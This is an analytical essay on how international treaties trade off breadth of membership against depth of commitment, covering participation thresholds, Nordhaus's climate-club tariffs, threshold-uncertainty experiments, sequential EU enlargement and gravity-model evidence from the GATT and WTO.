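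### Clauses that delay a treaty until enough states join

Finus says that almost all past environmental agreements had a minimum-participation clause, which keeps a treaty from taking effect until a certain number of states have ratified it. Finus also cites work showing that such clauses can make agreements more successful.

Suppose the treaty in the ten-state example needs all ten ratifications to take effect. When nine states have ratified, the last one gets 6.5 if it joins and nothing if it refuses, so it joins. The same is true of every state that expects the others to ratify. This requirement also protects the states that ratify early, because none of them is bound until all ten have ratified. With a threshold of seven, the treaty could end up with seven members getting 3.5 each and three outsiders getting 7 each.

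The clause is weak because governments may not stick to it. If the tenth state refused, the other nine could drop the requirement, go ahead and get 5.5 each instead of nothing. The tenth would then get 9, so it has good reason to test them. Gilligan's assumption that one refusal blocks the whole treaty has the same problem. A threshold of four would be believable, because three states wouldn't act alone, but it would produce only the group that would have formed anyway.

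The clause has some force because amending a treaty takes time and may require governments to ratify it again. But it deters free-riding only until the treaty takes effect. After that, a member can gain 2.5 by withdrawing, unless the treaty is also written to lapse if membership falls below the threshold.

### Paying states to join

Members could also compensate a state for joining. When a fifth state joins the group of four, it loses 2.5 and each of the original members gains 1, so they could pay it the 2.5 and still have 1.5 to share. But with five states acting, any original member can leave without stopping the rest, and would get 4 by doing so. Finus notes that such payments work better if some countries are committed to cooperating whatever the others do, but that assumption removes most of the problem the model was meant to explain.

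Nordhaus also objects that no division of a gain is stable if a majority can change it. Suppose three regions have 300 to divide. If each gets 100, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a new majority can then overturn that division too. He thinks the different emissions targets in the Kyoto Protocol had the same problem, which is one reason he prefers a single carbon price for all.

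This directly challenges the separate commitments that Gilligan favours, because they give governments more to fight over. But states can refuse a treaty that a majority tries to impose on them, so Nordhaus's example probably exaggerates the instability.

### A tariff on countries that stay outside

Nobody can keep an outsider from enjoying a more stable climate, but members can withhold other gains from cooperation, such as access to their markets at low tariffs. These gains are called excludable benefits. Nordhaus's climate club links the two kinds of benefit. Members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can reach through a tax, tradable permits or both, and they put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

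The tariff applies regardless of how much pollution a product caused. Nordhaus doubts that taxing imports by their carbon content would persuade many countries to join, though it may sound fairer. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a carbon duty on that electricity would put almost no pressure on American coal plants.

He illustrates the incentives with a club in which every other high-income country is a member and the target price is $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. Without a tariff, the United States would lose $1.2 billion a year by joining and gain $7.0 billion by staying out. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $35.5 billion by joining and lose $8.6 billion by staying out. Joining becomes attractive mainly because the United States could then charge the tariff on imports from the remaining outsiders, which is worth $36.7 billion a year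 in the model. This benefit would shrink as more countries joined.

Nordhaus then tested 44 versions of the club on fifteen countries and regions, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At $12.50 and $25 a ton, low tariffs attracted most or all of the regions. Even a 1% tariff brought in nine at $25. At $50, the club needed a higher tariff, and 6% brought in thirteen. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff.

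The most ambitious target failed because cutting emissions that far would have cost many countries more than the tariff. Their staying out also made the tariff a weaker threat, since it affects only exports to members. At middling tariff rates, the average global carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target. Full participation would have cut emissions by 36% at $50 and 72% at $100, but the club could not achieve it at the higher price.

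So a penalty can make an agreement both broad and deep, but the size of the penalty limits how broad and deep it can be. In the ten-state example, members would have to withhold something worth more than 2.5 from each outsider to make joining worthwhile for all. If the cost of acting doubled to 7, the penalty would have to exceed 6.

A small club may also have trouble getting started. Suppose each member can reduce an outsider's benefits by 0.3 without losing anything itself. Four members could impose a penalty of only 1.2, too little to make an outsider join. Nine could impose 2.7, enough to bring in a tenth, and no member would then want to leave. Both the group of four and the group of ten would be stable. Nordhaus designed his club for a large membership from the outset and says there are no clear answers about how it would begin.

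His results also depend on outsiders not retaliating with tariffs, which is a generous assumption, especially for a small club facing large trading partners. The tariff would conflict with current trade law, so he proposes amending the law to allow it and forbid retaliation. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. The tariff would also put more pressure on some countries than others. Canada joined in 88% of the versions with a tariff, India in 53% and South Africa, with its carbon-intensive economy, in 45%.

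Newer work supports the general idea, but with less optimistic numbers. Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, models many industries and global supply chains. In this model, adding carbon border taxes to existing tariffs achieves only 3.4% of what the best possible worldwide carbon pricing would. A club like Nordhaus's, which threatens outsiders with border taxes, achieves between 33 and 68%.

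### A catastrophe with a known threshold

The risk of a natural catastrophe can sometimes serve as the penalty for not contributing. Barrett's 2013 article considers a catastrophe that happens if total cuts fall short of a known threshold. If the other countries are doing their part and one country's refusal would bring the catastrophe on, that country has a strong reason to contribute. Countries then face a coordination problem, because each will contribute if it expects the others to but doesn't want to contribute in vain. A treaty is well suited to creating that expectation. Barrett credits the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol with changing states' incentives in a similar way.

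Barrett illustrates this with an earlier experiment in which six players had €40 each and needed to contribute €120 between them. If they fell short, each had a 90% chance of losing whatever money was left. Half of the ten groups failed. Barrett blames the rules, which did not allow the players to communicate, and works out what would happen if they could make a treaty. With six members, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one withdraws, the other five can safely reduce their total to €84, because the player that left will then find it worthwhile to pay the missing €36. That player keeps €4 instead of €20, so no member has a reason to withdraw.

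This depends on knowing where the threshold is. Suppose the ten states from the earlier example also face a disaster in which each would lose 5, and all ten must act to prevent it. If nine act, the tenth will too, because refusing would save it 2.5 but lose it 5 in the disaster. Now suppose the number of states that must act is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. Each additional state that acts then lowers the chance of disaster by only a tenth, which is worth 0.5 to that state, less than the 2.5 it would save by refusing.

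The uncertain disaster raises the benefit of each act from 1 to 1.5 for every state. The stable group shrinks from four states to three because three are now enough to make acting worthwhile for the members. All ten states would act only if the disaster caused each of them a loss of more than 25.

In Barrett's numerical example, slight uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe makes it much harder for a treaty to secure prevention. Twenty countries must together cut 600 units to avoid a catastrophe. If they know this threshold, prevention is worthwhile for the group if each country would otherwise lose at least 50, but a treaty can secure it only if each would lose at least 421. If the threshold could be anywhere from 590 to 610, the first figure rises to 55 and the second to 8,703. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes little difference by comparison, because countries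 in the model act on the average expected loss.

### Testing the theory with groups of students

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested these predictions on 400 students in Germany, who played a game in groups of ten without being told that it was about climate change. Each player could buy ten tokens at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and every token bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer tokens than the threshold, every member lost a further sum.

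Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 tokens and the loss €15. For ten others, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. For another ten, the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 tokens. The last ten groups knew neither figure. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

| What was uncertain | Average total proposed | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
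|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151.9 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149.1 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166.3 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167.0 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Players who didn't know the threshold proposed more than those who did but bought about half as much. This is because, within the uncertain range, an extra €1 token was worth about €0.20 to the buyer but €2 to the whole group, counting the ordinary return and a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of losing €15. Most players who didn't know the threshold bought fewer tokens than they had pledged, while 98% of those who knew it bought at least as many as they had pledged. In each of the two groups that knew the threshold but failed to reach it, one player bought far fewer tokens than pledged.

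The theory wrongly predicted that players facing an uncertain threshold would buy nothing. They bought almost eight tokens each on average, mostly the cheap ones. Students playing once for small sums are also a poor substitute for governments, which meet repeatedly and can punish one another. The comparison between the groups is still informative because their rules were otherwise similar and their results differed sharply.

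Later experiments suggest that the amount of uncertainty matters. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups cooperated when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and failed when it was wide. The effect may also depend on how demanding the threshold is. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell ran a ten-round game with 750 people in groups of five. Uncertainty did not significantly reduce contributions when the average threshold required half of the players' money, but it did when the average threshold required three-quarters.

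Hurlstone and his co-authors also tested warnings halfway through the game. In their earlier experiment, a warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds by 70% had no effect, but one that narrowed it by 90% raised contributions to about the level of groups that knew the threshold. In the newer experiment, the warnings also revealed that players would have to contribute more than they had thought. Contributions rose, but the total was not significantly higher than in groups that had faced a demanding and uncertain threshold from the start.

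If AI development has a point beyond which a catastrophe becomes likely, nobody can yet locate it as precisely as these results seem to require. Fear of crossing it might persuade many governments that the world needs restraint, but each would probably still hope that the others would be the ones to show it.

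## Starting small and admitting others later

Most real organisations add members over time, whereas the arguments so far treat an agreement as a single decision by states whose preferences never change. The European Community began with six members in the 1950s, and its successor, the European Union, has twenty-seven. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue that founders can use this kind of growth to soften the trade-off between breadth and depth. The most willing states found the agreement and set a demanding rule. They then admit each further state only once its preferences have moved far enough that admitting it brings an immediate benefit. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom expect this approach, called sequential construction, to produce deeper cooperation than an agreement that includes everyone from the start.

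### How founders can protect a strict rule

The model assumes a common rule that members can change only by a two-thirds vote. In Downs and colleagues' example, the original level set by five founders survives until the ninth member joins.

Suppose the founders settle on the level preferred by the middle one, state 3, and each newcomer is less willing than the last. With eight members, a change needs six votes, but only five states, 4 to 8, want a laxer rule. The ninth member supplies the sixth vote, but the rule moves only to the level state 4 prefers, because state 4 won't vote to go further.

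From then on, every third new member loosens the rule to the level preferred by the next state in line. If preferences never changed, an agreement that had grown to 31 members would have loosened its rule to the level preferred by the eleventh state. If the same 31 states had founded it together under the same voting rule and tightened a lax rule step by step, they would have stopped at the laxer level preferred by the twenty-first. Downs and colleagues call the stricter outcome a structure-induced equilibrium, meaning that the decision rules keep it in place even if most members would prefer something else.

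A simple majority would give the founders no such protection. With nine members, the rule would move to the preference of state 5, the one in the middle, whatever order the states joined in. Unanimity would protect a strict rule completely, but any newcomer could then block attempts to make it stricter.

### Why it matters who is inside when preferences change

Now suppose that states become more willing to accept strict rules over time. An agreement founded by everyone will tighten too, but it will lag behind what most of its members want. Under a two-thirds voting rule, it can't become stricter until the state that casts the last necessary vote agrees, and that state is one of the more reluctant ones. As preferences change, the agreement moves towards the level of strictness that this state wants.

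For example, the eleven states that pollute the same water prefer common limits ranging from 10 units for state 1 to 110 for state 11. Suppose all eleven found the agreement and compromise on 60, state 6's preference. Twenty years later, every state's preference has moved halfway towards state 1's. State 6 now wants a limit of 35, but a change needs eight votes and state 8 wants 45, so the members can only agree on 45. The agreement has become stricter, but it now matches state 8's preference instead of state 6's.

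If only the five most willing states create the agreement, they can start with a limit of 30. After twenty years, four of them want a limit of 25 or less, and four votes are enough to tighten it to 25. The other six states then join. Seven of the eleven members would now prefer a laxer limit, but they need eight votes to change it.

| | All eleven found the agreement | The five most willing found it |
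|---|---|---|
| Limit during the first twenty years | 60 | 30, for five states |
| Total pollution per year | 510 | 630 |
| Limit afterwards, with all eleven inside | 45 | 25 |
| Total pollution per year | 355 | 245 |

The totals assume that preferences change all at once after twenty years, and that a state without a binding limit pollutes at the level it prefers. The small start is worse by 120 units a year until the others join and better by 110 units a year afterward, so it would take almost 22 more years to make up for the first twenty. Sequential construction therefore accepts early losses in return for later gains, which is a poor choice if the harm is urgent or irreversible.

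Admitting the others too soon would lose much of the gain. If all six joined straight after the founding, they and states 4 and 5 would have the eight votes needed to relax the limit from 30 to 40. Twenty years later it would still be 40, because only six states would want anything stricter. The main harm from admitting newcomers is that the rule becomes harder to tighten later. With seven members, the five founders can still tighten it by voting together, but with eight, they need another member's vote.

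### When the sequence can work

The argument holds only if the founders are clearly more willing than the rest, outsiders' preferences move predictably toward the founders' preferences, and admission is slow enough for this to happen first.

Founders can't bring about most of the convergence themselves, so a government that starts with a small group is betting that economic trends will. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, thinks that governments usually change their minds for economic reasons, above all because new technology makes compliance cheaper. When European governments banned oil-based fluids for drilling new oil and gas wells, for example, it helped a great deal that water-based substitutes had become available. He also points to rising incomes, which seem to make countries care more about the environment, and to growing trade, which strengthens exporters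 against firms that want protection.

It is less clear from the model why a state would join once it is more willing. In the example, state 11 ends up preferring a limit of 60, so it is odd that it would accept 25 when it could stay outside and still enjoy the cleaner water. Sequential construction addresses the problem of reluctant members weakening a common rule, but it doesn't remove free-riding. It is most convincing where members can offer newcomers a benefit they can withhold from outsiders, such as entry to a large market.

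Downs and colleagues warn that their strategy is less suited to security than to any other field. One likely reason is that fear can rise or fall quickly. Another is that the states most worth restraining are often outside the agreement, and a pact among their rivals may alarm them. Two of the cases that Downs mentions have had mixed results since he wrote. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force without China and India. China joined in 1992, but India never has. In 1997 more than a hundred states were ready to sign a strict ban on landmines, but Iran, Iraq, Russia, China, India and Pakistan refused to take part. Of those six, only Iraq has joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the ban because they felt threatened by Russia. Under the model, their preferences should have settled over the decades, but they moved away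 from the treaty instead.

### The European Community as a test

Downs and colleagues tested their claims on the European Community, using trade data for 21 industrial countries from 1953 to 1992. Cooperation deepened in 30 of 34 years. The Community grew from six members to twelve over the same period, so admitting new members didn't stop cooperation from deepening.

It is much harder to show that the small start was responsible. There was only one European Community, so nobody can compare it with one that included Britain from the beginning. Downs asks how long it would have taken to win Britain over if France and Germany had offered it a weak, unthreatening agreement, and how much more slowly the Community would then have developed. Those are fair questions, but the trade data aren't enough to answer them, because trade among rich countries was also growing for other reasons, including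 the tariff cuts that governments made under the GATT.

The timing of admissions was also less deliberate than in the model. Britain first applied in 1961 but joined only in 1973, largely because President de Gaulle of France vetoed it twice. And not every member wanted widening to be compatible with depth. Margaret Thatcher argued in 1990 for admitting the new democracies of central and eastern Europe. A common explanation is that she hoped a wider Community would integrate more slowly, though this is probably incomplete, since she also admired those countries for overthrowing communism. Admission decisions belong to all the existing members, including any who would welcome a shallower agreement.

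### Twenty environmental agreements

The other test compared twenty environmental agreements, of which Downs and colleagues classed seven as sequential and thirteen as inclusive. On a five-point scale of depth, the sequential agreements averaged 3.43 and the inclusive ones 1.62. The sequential agreements also ended up with slightly more members, an average of 94 against 82. If these figures are a good guide, starting small did not reduce their eventual membership.

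The sample is very small, though, and the result depends on how the researchers classified the agreements. If two sequential agreements with a score of 4 belonged in the inclusive group instead, the gap between the averages would shrink by more than a quarter, from about 1.8 points to 1.3.

Sorting these agreements is hard because it depends on what the founders intended. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* defines an inclusive agreement as one that covers "nearly all of the states that its designers eventually hope to include", but founders rarely write down how many members they eventually hope to have. A treaty that began with a few states because the others had refused to sign can look just like one whose founders chose to start small. If it later grew, a researcher might wrongly infer that the founders had planned the growth.

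Downs gives more detail about what are probably the same seven agreements, which he and two colleagues drew from fifty environmental treaties that the United States had signed and that were in force. They scored each treaty's depth by how much behaviour had changed between its signing and recent published accounts of its effects. Membership of the seven sequential agreements had grown by 308% on average. A treaty that grew that much to reach 94 members would have started with about 23, so "small" may be misleading for some of these founding groups.

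The choice of treaties probably makes sequential construction look more reliable than it is. The strategy can fail because a small agreement collapses, or because it starts without the United States and the United States never joins, but a list of treaties in force would leave out both kinds of failure.

The sequential agreements also had much stronger enforcement than the inclusive ones, and across all fifty treaties depth and enforcement had a correlation of 0.74. This makes it hard to tell whether the seven did well because of the order in which states joined or because members could punish violations. Both the joining order and the enforcement might reflect how much the founders cared about the problem. Governments that care will choose strict rules, pay for enforcement and change their behaviour, and they might have done so in a larger group too.

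Downs's own account of why preferences change also creates a problem for his depth scores. He measures each treaty against behaviour on the day of signing. If a cheap substitute for a pollutant later comes onto the market, the treaty will score as deep even though many firms would have switched without it. The more prices and technology matter, the less we can learn about the treaties from his scores.

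An agreement can also grow without outsiders becoming more willing to join. Gilligan (2004) notes that much of the GATT's expansion was a formality, because former colonies of its members could join on easy terms. Their joining reflected decolonization more than any convergence in views on tariffs.

### What later enlargements did to the European Union

The European Union has expanded well beyond the twelve members that the 1998 article studied, and ten states joined on a single day in 2004. Later research doesn't support a simple rule that widening either prevents or helps deepening.

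Kelemen, Menon and Slapin (2014) argue in *Wider and deeper?* that the effect of admitting a new member depends on where its preferences lie among those of the existing members. A newcomer more reluctant than all the others can bring decisions to a standstill, which fits Tsebelis's theory of veto players. But Kelemen and colleagues also argue that such a member may help in the long run, because gridlock gives the others a reason to change their institutions in ways that make deepening easier. They support this with the European Union's history and data on federal states and other international organisations.

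Majority voting is the obvious example of such a change. When twelve governments can't agree unanimously, those that want progress have more reason to give up their vetoes than they had when there were six. The Single European Act, which extended majority voting to most of the rules needed for a single market, was signed in 1986, the year Spain and Portugal joined. The timing doesn't prove that enlargement caused the reform, but the 1998 model leaves out this possibility because it keeps the voting rule fixed. If members can change the rule, admitting a reluctant state early may do less lasting harm than the eleven-state example suggests.

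Schneider (2014), in *Domestic Politics and the Widening-Deepening Trade-Off in the European Union*, questions the assumption that preferences converge. She argues that disagreement among the members depends partly on who has joined, but also rises and falls as elections and new coalitions change their governments. A state that looked safe to admit may later elect a government that opposes further integration, and so may a founder. A deadlock that people blame on enlargement may also end at the next election. Widening may therefore do less lasting damage than some people fear, but waiting for the right moment to admit a state also seems less likely to work, because a state that joins when it is most willing may become less so and remain a member for decades.

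EU widening and deepening also influence each other. *Towards a theoretical link between EU widening and deepening* (Umbach and Hofmann, 2009) sums up four years of work by a network of European researchers, who found no regular strength or direction in that influence. The enlargements of 2004 and 2007 created much of the pressure for the reforms in the Lisbon Treaty, since institutions built for fewer members now had to serve twenty-seven. Delays in ratifying the treaty then probably made further enlargement harder. If each process affects the other, a chart on which both rise together can't show which sequence works better.

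Umbach and Hofmann also separate deepening from what they call broadening, in which the Union takes up more subjects without binding its members more tightly on any of them. After a large enlargement, governments may keep launching joint activities while avoiding hard commitments. Counting new policies would then make it seem that the Union was still deepening.

The Union has partly avoided the problem by letting some members go further than others. Six of the twenty-seven members still don't use the euro, and the rest adopted it without waiting for them. *Ever closer or ever wider?* (2014), a study of public opinion, notes that the eurozone crisis revived debate about this "differentiated integration".

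### Broad first and deeper later

The opposite strategy is to bring nearly every state into a weak agreement and strengthen it over time. Downs calls its supporters transformationalists because they expect membership itself to transform what governments want, whereas in the sequential model preferences change for outside reasons while the founders wait. Transformationalists think that officials who meet every year learn about the problem, hear one another's arguments and get used to the idea of joint action, and that their governments gradually become willing to accept duties they would have refused at the start.

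Downs finds four recommendations in this literature. Membership should be universal or nearly so. The first obligations should be soft, with few targets or deadlines. Changes should require near-unanimous agreement, and members should deal with violations through negotiation instead of punishment. If participation changes minds, it makes sense to include the most reluctant states, whose minds most need changing. The other three recommendations reassure those states that nobody will force a stricter rule on them after they join.

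In treaty law, this strategy usually takes the form of a framework convention. States first agree on broad goals and a procedure for further talks, then add protocols, which are separate agreements that contain the specific duties. *From public health to international law*, written during the preparations for a treaty on tobacco, explains that this approach is attractive because governments don't have to settle every dispute in one document and can divide a daunting set of obligations into manageable pieces. Taylor and Bettcher, in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, describe the approach as incremental but still legally binding, which distinguishes it from a declaration.

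The tobacco treaty shows both the appeal and the risk of leaving much of the difficult bargaining for later. Doing so let negotiators finish the convention quickly, in February 2003, after six sessions in less than two and a half years. According to ASIL's *World Health Organization's Framework Convention for Tobacco Control*, the parties were then expected to negotiate protocols on matters such as advertising, product regulation, illicit trade and liability. The protocol on illicit trade came into force only in 2018, and far fewer states have joined it than the convention.

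A broad start has other advantages that the voting models leave out. States that helped write the rules may feel more bound by them. Downs accepts that outsiders could resent an agreement they had no part in creating and refuse to join even after their interests had changed. If that happened often, the small group would stay small, and its extra depth might not make up for the missing members. By his proposed test, starting small is better if a deep agreement gains members faster than a broad one gains depth.

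He doubts that broad agreements reliably gain depth. Governments don't have to join a treaty to learn from it, because journalists and campaigners bring the same information to outsiders. Talking also often fails to change anyone's position, as decades of negotiation between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus have shown. And when some states are much easier to persuade than others, including everyone means the willing ones must hold back until the rest agree.

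His evidence comes from the same fifty treaties. He compared the seven sequential agreements with fourteen broad ones that had all the features transformationalists recommend. The typical broad agreement achieved significantly less cooperation, and nearly a third of the fourteen appeared to achieve nothing. The difference remained significant after he controlled for the number of members. Downs, Danish and Barsoom published a fuller critique of the transformational model in 2000.

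This is a reason for caution about broad beginnings, but the comparison is a little unfair to them. The researchers chose the fourteen partly because they began with soft duties and weak enforcement, so it isn't surprising that they had changed behaviour less. Some may also have been too young to judge. A more relevant measure would be how much each agreement deepened per decade. Downs reports how fast the sequential agreements grew but not how fast the broad ones deepened, so his own test of speed is incomplete. He says only that the results "raise the prospect" that small agreements grow more easily than broad ones deepen, and he doesn't think the sequential approach is always better, or even always possible.

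Other research confirms that agreements do not deepen automatically. *Intergovernmental institutions*, a review of work on environmental bodies, notes that some treaties never take effect and others are never modified, while a few expand their scope considerably. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, consider deep cooperation much harder to organise than the shallow coordination states had achieved on climate by then.

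Governments can also combine the two sequences. A protocol binds only the states that ratify it, so a willing minority can accept demanding obligations inside a convention that nearly everyone has joined. Sabel and Victor hope that the Paris Agreement on climate change will work somewhat like this, with small groups tackling particular problems under it and diplomats later combining the results into larger agreements. The small groups would already have a forum for recruiting new members, and outsiders would have less reason to feel shut out. But if the whole membership has to approve the text of a protocol, reluctant states can weaken it before the willing ones can sign.

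## Evidence from trade agreements

Trade is a good test of whether an agreement becomes shallower as it gains members, because customs records show what countries have bought from one another. Twenty-three states negotiated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. Both have usually decided by consensus, which should give reluctant members plenty of influence.

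### What membership adds to trade

Economists usually estimate the effect of a trade agreement with a gravity model, which predicts that two countries will trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. They then check whether members of the agreement trade more with each other than the model predicts. If the model predicts imports of $100 million for each pair of members, and the actual average is $108 million, membership seems to have raised imports by 8%.

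The extra trade measures how deeply an agreement changes what governments do, because it would not appear if they cut their tariffs as promised but kept the same goods out by other means.

In their 2021 draft, Bearce and colleagues applied this method to 681,086 annual records of one country's imports from another, covering 1948 to 2012. They gave every pair of countries its own baseline, which accounts for fixed features such as distance and a shared language. They also gave every importer and every exporter a separate baseline for each year, to account for anything that affects all of a country's trade, such as a recession. Finally, they controlled for preferential trade agreements, whose members charge one another lower tariffs than they charge other countries.

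Earlier studies had usually treated the GATT and the WTO as one institution. Joint membership was associated with about 8% more imports when the two were combined, and with about 7% more for the GATT and 15% more for the WTO when they were separated. The difference between the GATT and the WTO was statistically significant only when the effect was estimated separately for each period. Sharing a preferential trade agreement was associated with about 51% more imports. Most of these agreements have few members, so this is consistent with the idea that small groups make deeper agreements, but governments also tend to sign them with partners they already expect to trade with more.

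### How the effect changed as members joined

To test for a trade-off, Bearce and colleagues let the effect of membership vary with n, the number of members in a given year. They counted every state equally because any of them could block a consensus. The count starts at ten, since only ten of the twenty-three negotiating states had joined by the middle of 1948. Their main estimates are

effect of joint GATT membership = 0.33 − 0.06 × ln(n)

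effect of joint WTO membership = 7.50 − 1.49 × ln(n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The minus signs mean that the effect shrinks as members join. The effects are on a logarithmic scale, on which 0.18 means about 20% more imports.

The GATT's estimated effect on imports was 0.18 when its membership was smallest. By about 1964, when it had about 60 members, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The WTO's effect was strongest in 1995, when it had 98 members, and was no longer statistically significant at about 148 members, which it had by 2005. The draft reports a 1995 effect of 0.39, or about 48% more imports, but its printed coefficients imply about 0.67, so the size of the WTO's initial effect is less certain than its decline as membership grew.

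The paper repeats the analysis with two other methods. One keeps the pairs of countries that did not trade and gives more weight to large trade flows. The other uses an older dataset with fewer controls, and counts territories and states that took part in the GATT without formally joining.

| Method | GATT | WTO |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | Strongest with 10 members, insignificant from about 60 | Strongest with 98 members, insignificant from about 148 |
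| Including pairs with no trade | No significant effect at any size | Significant only below about 125 members |
| Fewer controls, informal participants included | About 125% more imports at the smallest size, weaker later but always significant | Insignificant from about 134 members |

An effect can lose statistical significance without having clearly declined, so the slopes matter more than the thresholds. In the main estimates, the GATT's slope is −0.06 with a standard error of 0.05, so it could easily be zero. With data from the GATT years alone, the slope is −0.10 with the same standard error, a borderline result. The WTO's slope is about three times its standard error. The evidence of a decline under the GATT is much stronger with fewer controls, but those estimates are the most likely to mix the effect of membership with other changes in the world economy. The case for a decline is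 fairly good for the WTO and weaker for the GATT.

### Consensus as the explanation

The GATT's text allowed majority voting, but its members soon began deciding by consensus. Bearce and colleagues argue that consensus made new rules harder to agree on as membership grew. In the four rounds of talks between 1949 and 1961, which had 20 to 40 members, tariff cuts were much smaller than in 1947. The members also failed to ban the other barriers that governments were using in place of tariffs. Consensus may not be the whole reason, because tariffs were very high after the war and members could make the easiest cuts in the first round.

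Consensus also weakened enforcement. Panels knew that the losing government could block their rulings, so they tended to avoid controversial issues. Bearce and colleagues cite a study by Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt, who found that defendants complied fully with only two-fifths of the rulings against them and did not comply at all with nearly a third.

Blocked rulings are harder to blame on the number of members. A defendant with a veto can block a ruling whether the organisation has ten members or a hundred, and it has the strongest motive to do so. The WTO changed the procedure so that only a consensus could reject a panel's report, but any member can still block appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals. The United States did so repeatedly, and by December 2019 the body had one judge left, when it needed three to hear a case. The United States was one of the GATT's first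 ten members, so it would have had this veto even if membership had stayed at ten.

Bearce and colleagues concede one large exception to their argument. The Uruguay Round, which ran from 1986 to 1994, extended the rules to services and intellectual property and created the stronger dispute procedure, although more than a hundred states belonged to the GATT by the end. Following the legal scholar Richard Steinberg, they attribute the result to the "raw use of power" by the United States and the European Community. They therefore claim only that deepening becomes rarer as an organisation grows. The next round, which began in Doha in 2001, effectively ended in stalemate in 2015.

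The Uruguay Round agreement of 1994 is an awkward exception to the pattern that wider membership makes deep agreement harder, because it was the most important reform in the history of the trading system and came when membership was near its peak. If the United States and the European Community could override the reluctance of a hundred states then, the later deadlock might be due as much to their declining influence as to the states that joined afterwards.

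### Other reasons the effect could have declined

Membership grew almost every year, so the effect of the organisation's size is hard to separate from other changes over time. The yearly baselines remove changes in a country's trade with the whole world, but not changes in how much members favour one another over outsiders. Members sometimes give an outsider the same low tariffs they give one another, as the United States did for China from 1980, two decades before China joined the WTO. If this practice became more common, the measured benefit of membership would shrink even if every member kept its promises. The problem is worse for the WTO, whose membership in the data ranged only from 98 to about 155 and left few outsiders for comparison.

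Later joiners may also have gained less from membership than the founders did. Suppose membership raises trade among ten founders by 20%, and fifty states then join without any effect on their own trade. The agreement now covers 1,770 pairs of countries, of which only 45 are pairs of founders, so the average effect per pair falls to about 0.5%. A researcher who looked only at this average would conclude that the agreement had become almost worthless as it grew, even though the founders had lost nothing.

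This could well have happened in the GATT, since many former colonies joined on easy terms. It fits the WTO less well. Bearce and colleagues point out that the terms for joining have tended to become more demanding over time, which should have made the average effect stronger. An estimate of trade among the founders alone would help settle the question, but the draft doesn't include one. The decline is consistent with a trade-off between breadth and depth, but it doesn't show that new members weakened what the old ones did.

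### First agreements and later ones

Chacha and Nussipov (2021) argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off appears when several states negotiate their first preferential agreement together. As the group grows, its members' preferences differ more, so they can agree on less.

In theory, there should be no trade-off between breadth and depth when the same kind of group returns to negotiate a follow-up agreement, because its members have learned from the first. Nor should there be one when an existing regional bloc negotiates with an outside country. An agreement between the European Union and Chile would bind twenty-eight states, but only two parties would have to reach a deal. The bloc's members settle their differences through their own institutions, so the talks resemble those between two countries. A test on 234 trade agreements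 supported the argument.

Governments in a bloc still have differences and must agree on what their negotiators may offer, but they can do so under rules they accepted long before. It is also uncertain how much states learn from a first agreement. Groups whose first attempt went badly are less likely to make a second, so the states that negotiate follow-up agreements may have been better at cooperating from the start. Even so, the result casts doubt on whether the number of members, the measure Bearce and colleagues use, captures how hard it is to reach a deal.

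### Agreements among some WTO members

WTO members that can't get everyone to agree may go ahead in a smaller group, through what trade lawyers call a plurilateral agreement. Participants in the Information Technology Agreement, for example, have abolished tariffs on hundreds of products, including those from WTO members outside the agreement. Outsiders can therefore free-ride, but they have little left to gain from it because the participants already account for the vast majority of world trade in those products, according to *Plurilateral Trade Agreements* (Chochua, Lake and Willmann, 2026). The participants' share of trade matters more here than the number of states taking part.

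Participants in the Government Procurement Agreement open public contracts to one another's firms but, as the Global Solutions Initiative notes, don't have to extend this access to other WTO members. Because outsiders can be excluded, the agreement can work with lower coverage than one whose benefits extend to all WTO members, and outsiders have a reason to join.

Chochua and colleagues modelled three countries that can choose between preferential agreements and open agreements limited to one sector. When exclusion or free-riding stops preferential agreements from spreading, open agreements can still cut tariffs further without displacing existing agreements. The model concerns tariffs, which a government can lower without anyone's permission. Adding an agreement to the WTO's rulebook is harder because it requires the consent of all members, including those that don't take part.

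That requirement caused two disputes in 2026. India, the only country opposed, blocked the addition of an agreement to make foreign investment easier, according to The Indian Express' *India was against plurilateral deals. Is that stance shifting after BRICS summit?* (2026). India argued that the agreement threatened the WTO's founding principles and that members should first agree on safeguards for all such deals. The other dispute was over the Agreement on Electronic Commerce. Its participants had finished the substance in 2024, but other members blocked its formal inclusion. On March 28, 2026, 67 members that account for about 70% of world trade decided to apply it anyway under interim arrangements, as PCtipp's *Neues Abkommen für den digitalen Handel* reports.

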